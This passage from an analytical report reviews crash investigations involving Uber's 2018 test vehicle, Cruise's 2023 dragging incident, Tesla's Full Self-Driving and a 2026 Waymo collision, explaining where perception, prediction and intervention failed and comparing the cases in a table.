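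After the delay, the software would brake as hard as the limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the vehicle gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

The software gave no alert when the delay began and gave one only 0.2 seconds before impact. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

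The SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed by about 4 mph, to about 35 mph. Uber later allowed braking to build up faster, raising the limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no delay, the SUV would have hit the woman at about 23 mph, ignoring any lag in the brakes. The higher limit alone would have reduced the impact speed by at most about 1 mph, because only 0.2 seconds remained after the delay.

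A correct prediction would have helped more than either change. Uber simulated the accident with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the simulation, this software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than four seconds before it, and prevented the crash.

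The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which worked like a safety filter and could brake when it detected an impending collision. Uber switched it off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the accident with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the SUV to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the same model of car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

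The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Uber had therefore left the last part of the check, intervening, largely to a person. The NTSB concluded from earlier research that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they become less attentive as the system becomes more reliable.

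### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against a red light when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car hit her too. The Cruise car stopped briefly and then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

Cruise commissioned both reports in its filing, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. The public version of Exponent's analysis has long redactions. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, but the firm still criticised Cruise's conduct. By the morning after the accident, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise did not mention this in its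 first meetings with national and state regulators and relied on playing a video, which connection problems may have kept the regulators from seeing properly.

According to Exponent, a deep-learning model predicted the paths of the road users around the car, and a separate planner used these predictions. Before the first collision, the software correctly classified and tracked the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths became consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own. It did not evaluate what might happen if the Nissan hit the woman.

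The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. At that moment the software predicted that neither she nor the Nissan would enter the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph. It began to brake only 0.25 seconds before impact, after detecting that something occupied the space ahead, and hit her at 18.6 mph. This was again a failure of prediction, but here the software had good information about both road users and did not predict how they would affect each other.

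Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a human driver probably could not have avoided her. Yet it also calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. A car that reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had about two seconds more. Unless the redacted passages explain the discrepancy, the conclusion about the car seems too lenient.

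### Pulling over with a person underneath

The second failure came after the impact. The software located the collision using the positions of tracked objects just before it happened. The woman was lying in front of the car, so low that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and registered a side impact instead of a frontal one.

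Because the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side collision, its response was to stop in the outermost lane, out of traffic, instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the position as a stopping place. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, started moving again less than a tenth of a second later, and reached 7.7 mph.

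Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The check therefore responded to harm already under way and did not predict it.

The public parts of Exponent's analysis describe rules that link the type of collision to a manoeuvre, but no prediction of what pulling over would do to a person under the car. The redacted parts might describe one. Better prediction might not have helped, because if the software estimated the woman's position as beside the car rather than under it, even a perfect model of the car's movement could have predicted that pulling over was harmless.

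A simpler rule that requires no prediction could have prevented the dragging. After any possible contact with a person, the car would stay still until somebody had checked. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise changed its software and recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with the update. But a stopped car can block traffic or be in danger of a second collision, which is why Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some impacts.

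### Tesla's driver-assistance system

In March 2026, NHTSA began a more detailed stage of an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in about 3.2 million vehicles. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents that the agency planned to examine.

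The investigation concerns a component that should detect when glare or other conditions degrade the camera images and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this component failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

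Tesla began developing an update to the component in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also cites Tesla's public statements that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the problem with glare. The agency did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, which is another reason not to calculate an accident rate from these cases. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026.

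NHTSA says little about FSD's design beyond its use of cameras and software to project a path based on traffic signals, other road users and the road. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 uses a single end-to-end neural network for driving on city streets, but it reached customers in early 2024, after the fatal crash in November 2023. We also can't tell from end-to-end training whether a network compares possible outcomes, as the Sokoban agent showed. These crashes therefore aren't evidence about reactive policies. A planner using the same camera images could also have failed to avoid a vehicle it had not detected.

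NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by FSD, such as running red lights. It covered 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to the news agency Xinhua. These figures don't show whether FSD failed to recognise the red lights, which would be a fault in perception, or recognised them and drove on, which would be a fault in the choice of action.

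### A child between parked cars

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had stepped out of a car in a queue and walked quickly into the road between two vehicles. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, gives the Waymo's speed as 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. The car braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries. NTSB had not determined a cause, and its account does not describe how the software predicts or plans.

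The accident raises the question of how a check should account for people the car's sensors can't yet detect. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 8 m/s², a car travelling at 17 mph needs about 5 metres to stop. If a child steps out closer than that, the car can't stop before reaching her. At 10 mph it would need only about 2 metres, but the software would have to slow the car beforehand because a child might be hidden between the cars. A stored speed limit for driving past queues outside schools would have the same effect without any prediction at run time. The preliminary account does not say whether Waymo's software accounted for hidden pedestrians, or how far away the girl was when it detected her.

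None of these investigations involved a VLA, so they provide no direct evidence about how VLAs behave in use. The table compares the four cases, with two rows for Cruise because its software failed in different ways before and after the impact. The table lists the perceived state separately from the three parts of the check because every prediction starts from that state.

| Case | Perceived state | Predicted outcome | Judgement | Power to intervene |
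|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Detected the woman but never classified her as a pedestrian | No collision until 1.2 s before impact | Recognised the emergency too late | Hard braking suppressed; relied on the operator |
| Cruise, before impact | Tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly until they collided | Neither would enter its lane | Found no conflict with its plan | Could brake, but began 0.25 s before impact |
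| Cruise, after impact | Placed the woman at the side of the car | None described publicly | Chose to pull over after a supposed side impact | Could have stayed still |
| Tesla FSD | Missed or lost the vehicle ahead in some crashes | Not public | Missed poor visibility or recognised it late | Relied on the driver, with late or missing alerts |
| Waymo | Not yet public | Not yet public | Not yet public | Braked, but still hit the girl |
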